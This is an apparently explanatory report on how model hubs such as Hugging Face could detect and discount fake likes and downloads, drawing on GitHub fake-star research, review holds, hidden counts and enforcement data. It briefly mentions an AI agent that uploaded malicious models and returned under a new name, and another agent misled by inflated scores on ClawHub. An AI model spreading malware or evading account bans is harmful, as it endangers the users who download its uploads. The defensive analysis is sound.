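Evidence from GitHub suggests that checking account age alone would catch only a minority of fakes. About 32% of the accounts in fake star campaigns were active for a single day, and the rest were active for about as long as ordinary users who star projects.

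Fake accounts are easier to tell from real ones by their activity. He et al. found that 78% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns did almost nothing except star repositories. Another 7% mostly starred and copied repositories, perhaps because their owners sold both services. The remaining 15% also uploaded code and created repositories, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether these accounts were real.

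Hugging Face would need a different measure of activity, because a rule that favoured people who upload models would ignore most of its honest users, who publish nothing. According to Huang, the hub has more than 18 million users but only a little over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Even if each of these had a different owner, about three quarters of users would have published nothing.

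Giving more weight to likes from accounts that had downloaded the model would be fairer, but it would add only a little work for an attacker. Someone with 667 fake accounts could make each one request the model first. The weighting would also discount likes from honest people who had tried the model on a website or downloaded it without signing in.

Weighting likes by account age would give new users less influence over the trending ranking, even if the hub increased the weight of their existing likes as their accounts got older. Trending appears to depend on the past week's likes, so a new user's like would reach full weight too late to affect the ranking.

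### Detecting accounts that act together

The simplest way to detect a group of fake accounts is to look for similar usernames. Dropping likes from accounts that matched the two username patterns HiddenLayer found would have left the fake OpenAI model with 10 of its 667 likes.

The username filter would have worked extremely well against this attack, but it would probably fail against the next one, because an attacker who knew about it could rename the accounts or generate names in another style within minutes. It would also discard likes from real users. If 30% of honest users had names that fit the patterns, a model with 1,000 honest likes would show only 700. Nobody has published the real percentage. Usernames are therefore useful clues for investigators, but a poor basis for an automatic rule.

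Fake accounts that act together are harder to disguise than a single one, because someone who sells likes has to deliver many of them quickly. Hao He and colleagues say that GitHub could immediately use StarScout, their tool for finding throwaway and coordinated accounts, to discount suspicious stars.

If the 667 accounts had done almost nothing besides liking this repository, StarScout's rule for throwaway accounts would probably have caught them, since far more than 50 of them liked it. Its rule for coordinated groups requires activity on at least ten repositories, so it would have missed accounts that liked only this one. Hugging Face could do better than either rule because it can also see when and where people created their accounts.

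Speed would be the main difficulty. StarScout searches months of data, while the fake OpenAI model was online for less than a day. To work faster, the hub could check only the few hundred models gaining likes fastest, since a model pushed onto the trending list with fake likes would have to be among them.

Sellers can adapt to this kind of detection too. Facebook has used the algorithm that StarScout borrows, and He and colleagues describe research in which sellers of Facebook likes evaded such methods by imitating real users and avoiding sudden bursts. But slow delivery is less useful to an attacker who needs a model to trend before anyone finds the malware, so even an imperfect detector might force attackers to choose between gaining popularity quickly and avoiding detection.

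Platforms often limit the effect of fake engagement. Under Meta's *inauthentic sharing* policy, Facebook reduces the distribution of posts from people or pages that artificially boost their own engagement. A hub could similarly leave suspicious likes out of its ranking without telling the accounts' owners, which is known as shadowbanning.

Shadowbanning keeps attackers from learning which fake accounts the hub has identified, so they may go on paying for useless ones. But honest users flagged by mistake won't know either, and can't appeal. The hub could tell them after a few weeks, when the information would be less useful to an attacker. The hub would also have to update the public count in batches, because a count that changes instantly lets an attacker test accounts one by one.

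A detector for fake likes could also help staff decide which models to check for malware. Scanning the whole hub produces mostly false alarms, but spam and malware are common among GitHub repositories with fake star campaigns. If the same is true of models, staff would waste much less time by starting with models that have suspicious likes.

When a model hub removes fake accounts, it could also check what those accounts promoted. Hao He and colleagues suspect that GitHub doesn't always do this, because they found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online.

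A platform could find more fake accounts by buying likes for a test page and recording which accounts deliver them. An earlier study described by He and colleagues caught 1,023 GitHub accounts this way and used their behaviour to identify 63,872 more suspects. In their own study, He and colleagues decided not to buy stars because it would fund the sellers and create spam for other developers. A hub would face the same objection, though a few small purchases might be worth it if they exposed thousands of accounts.

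### Checking models before they trend

Hugging Face could keep models from new accounts off the trending page until a person has reviewed them. A reviewer would have had a good chance of catching the fake OpenAI model, because comparing its page with the real one for a few minutes would have revealed the changed instructions.

The work would be manageable because the trending page is short. If 40 unfamiliar models qualified each day and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take ten hours a day, which two employees could handle. Reviewing all of the hub's more than 3 million models at the same speed would take about 800,000 hours.

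Honest newcomers would lose some early attention, which may matter a lot because interest in a new model can fade within weeks. This would affect more than a few people, since Hugging Face (2026) reports that individual users were the fourth most popular source of new trending models. A user in the forum thread *Trending* had already complained that ordering applications by likes favoured large, established projects over new ones.

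A fairer rule would hold a model for review only when it was about to enter the top 50 and its owner had no reviewed models. The rule wouldn't affect most newcomers, and the others would usually wait a few hours. Hugging Face would need reviewers at weekends, because otherwise attackers would publish on Friday evening.

Attackers could get around a rule based only on account age by using older accounts, as those behind the thousands of fake game-cheat pages did in November 2026. The hold would also have to stay with an account when its name changes. ThreatRoundup reports that the account used by the ARTEX agent, which uploaded malicious models the same month, returned under a new name five hours after its first attempt.

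Any later change to the files would require another review. Two of the five malicious models that Düzgün found were harmless when the attacker uploaded them.

The review would affect only attacks that rely on the trending page. There is no sign that the fake Qwen2 models or those five models reached that page, so the review probably wouldn't have helped their victims. People can also find a fake by searching for its name or following a link from another website.

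He et al. found that few repositories with fake star campaigns reached GitHub's trending pages. This is the closest thing to a result, but GitHub hasn't published a test of whether its ranking algorithm kept the others out.

### Hiding or rounding counts

A hub could hide a model's download and like counts for its first week, so that inflated counts couldn't persuade anyone during that time. The fake OpenAI model lasted less than a day, so users would never have seen its 244,000 downloads or 667 likes.

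A hub that hid new models' popularity counts would also have to leave them out of its search results, its sorting options and the data it sends to other programs. Otherwise, fake counts could still affect ranking. On ClawHub, an AI agent chose Silverfort's test skill because of its high score, which depended partly on fake downloads.

Honest newcomers would lose a way to show early success, and users would have less information for judging a model. Some users might examine the model more carefully, while others might rely even more on the owner's name, which attackers can imitate.

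PyPI is a large registry that works without displaying download counts on its package pages. Shen and Sood found that fake downloads there brought in no real ones, as we would expect if hiding counts works, but they didn't run the same experiment with visible counts.

Rounding download counts is less promising. If a hub replaced exact numbers with labels such as "10,000+" and "100,000+", an attacker would need only enough downloads to reach the next label. The fake OpenAI model would have had the same label with 100,000 downloads as with 244,000. Rounding makes it harder for attackers to test which fake downloads the hub has ignored, but updating the counts once a day would do that too, without making popularity easier to fake.

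### Secret or published formulas

If a hub publishes its ranking formula, attackers can see exactly what to fake. In Reddit's old published formula, getting ten times as many votes improved a post's rank as much as posting it 12.5 hours later, so an attacker could calculate how many fake votes to buy.

But if the formula is secret, outsiders can't check whether it is fair or whether it works. A fake model also reached first place on Hugging Face even though the site had not published its trending formula.

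A model hub would do better to publish its general rules and keep the exact thresholds private. Hugging Face could say that it counts recent likes, gives less weight to new accounts and ignores coordinated groups, without revealing how many days or accounts trigger each rule. Independent researchers could check the details under a confidentiality agreement and report how many honest users the rules affected.

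A broader objection is that any count people rely on will attract cheating. The paper by He and colleagues opens with a version of this idea from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote that using an indicator for decisions makes it more subject to "corruption pressures". If Hugging Face replaced downloads with a count of accounts, people would start faking accounts.

Any popularity count can very likely be faked, but some are harder to fake than others. Faking requests from one computer costs almost nothing, while maintaining thousands of believable accounts takes money and time. A change is worthwhile if it makes faking cost more than most attackers expect to earn. It won't stop someone who expects to steal $500,000 from one victim, so even a much better count wouldn't show that a model is safe.

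### Hugging Face's rules and recent changes

Hugging Face forbids some kinds of artificial engagement. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces part of its content policy as of 11 May 2026, four days after HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI model. The policy bans "incentivizing manipulation" of the hub's metrics, such as exchanging rewards for likes. It also bans excessive bulk activity, unauthorised bots and using proxies, which hide a user's real address, to get around restrictions. It isn't clear whether any of these rules were new in May.

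The wording doesn't cover someone who raises their own model's downloads with a script, because they aren't giving anyone an incentive. Hugging Face would have to rely on its more general bans on bots and bulk activity. Other platforms are more explicit. YouTube's *Spam Policy* covers bots as well as rewards, and views and subscribers as well as likes, but allows people to ask viewers for a like. Meta prohibits buying, selling or exchanging likes, shares, views and follows.

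A clearer rule would help honest users understand what is allowed, but it wouldn't deter people who are already breaking the rule against malware. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI model after HiddenLayer reported it, and confirmed that the model broke its terms of service. The company doesn't seem to have said what happened to the 667 accounts.

The company also doesn't always explain its enforcement decisions. When Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model advertised for cyberattacks but left similar ones online, it didn't answer.

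Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced any change to how it counts downloads or ranks trending models since May 2026, but it has improved its search filters. On 28 May, it introduced an option that hides modified versions of other models, and on 30 June it announced a filter for models that fit a user's hardware. The first makes results easier to browse, but a fake that presents itself as an original would presumably still appear.

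Later entries in Hugging Face's changelog describe a filter by author, which is more useful against fakes. Someone who limits a search to OpenAI's account won't see another account's copy, however many likes it has. But the filter only helps people who know the exact name of the real account and remember to filter by it.

### What enforcement has achieved elsewhere

GitHub removes many fake accounts but seems to miss many that sellers reuse. He et al. checked how many of the accounts StarScout had linked to fake star campaigns were gone by January 2025.

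| Accounts | Share gone |
|---|---|
| Throwaway accounts in campaigns | 72.29% |
| Accounts in campaigns that acted in coordinated groups | 48.83% |
| Random sample of accounts that star projects | 3.54% |

About half of the coordinated accounts were still on GitHub. StarScout may have flagged some of these by mistake, and some of the missing accounts may have belonged to people who left voluntarily. Still, reusable accounts are more valuable to a seller, so removing mainly throwaway accounts would do limited damage to the business.

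GitHub's response to reported malware looks better. He and colleagues reported 130 phishing repositories, and all were gone by August 2025. They also reported two accounts, with 213 and 139 repositories, that existed almost entirely to manipulate search engines. One account disappeared, while the other still had 17 repositories. They didn't report accounts merely suspected of giving fake stars, because they couldn't rule out mistakes, so these results don't show how GitHub would have handled such reports.

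Removal totals alone can't show whether a platform is reducing fake activity. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that the amount of spam the company acts on depends both on spammers' tactics and on its ability to detect them, so a higher total could mean better enforcement or more spam. App stores' totals for fake ratings and reviews have the same weakness, because they leave out the fakes that nobody caught.

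Meta's report distinguishes the prevalence of spam, meaning how common it is, from the amount Meta acts on. Hugging Face could estimate the prevalence of fake likes by using its private account data to investigate a random sample of 1,000 likes each month. If 80 were fake, the estimate would be 8%, give or take about 2 percentage points. Likes on trending models would need a separate sample, because a fake like does more damage there than on a model few people see. If Hugging Face published both estimates before and after changing its rules, readers could see whether fake likes had become less common. No platform seems to have published such evidence so far.
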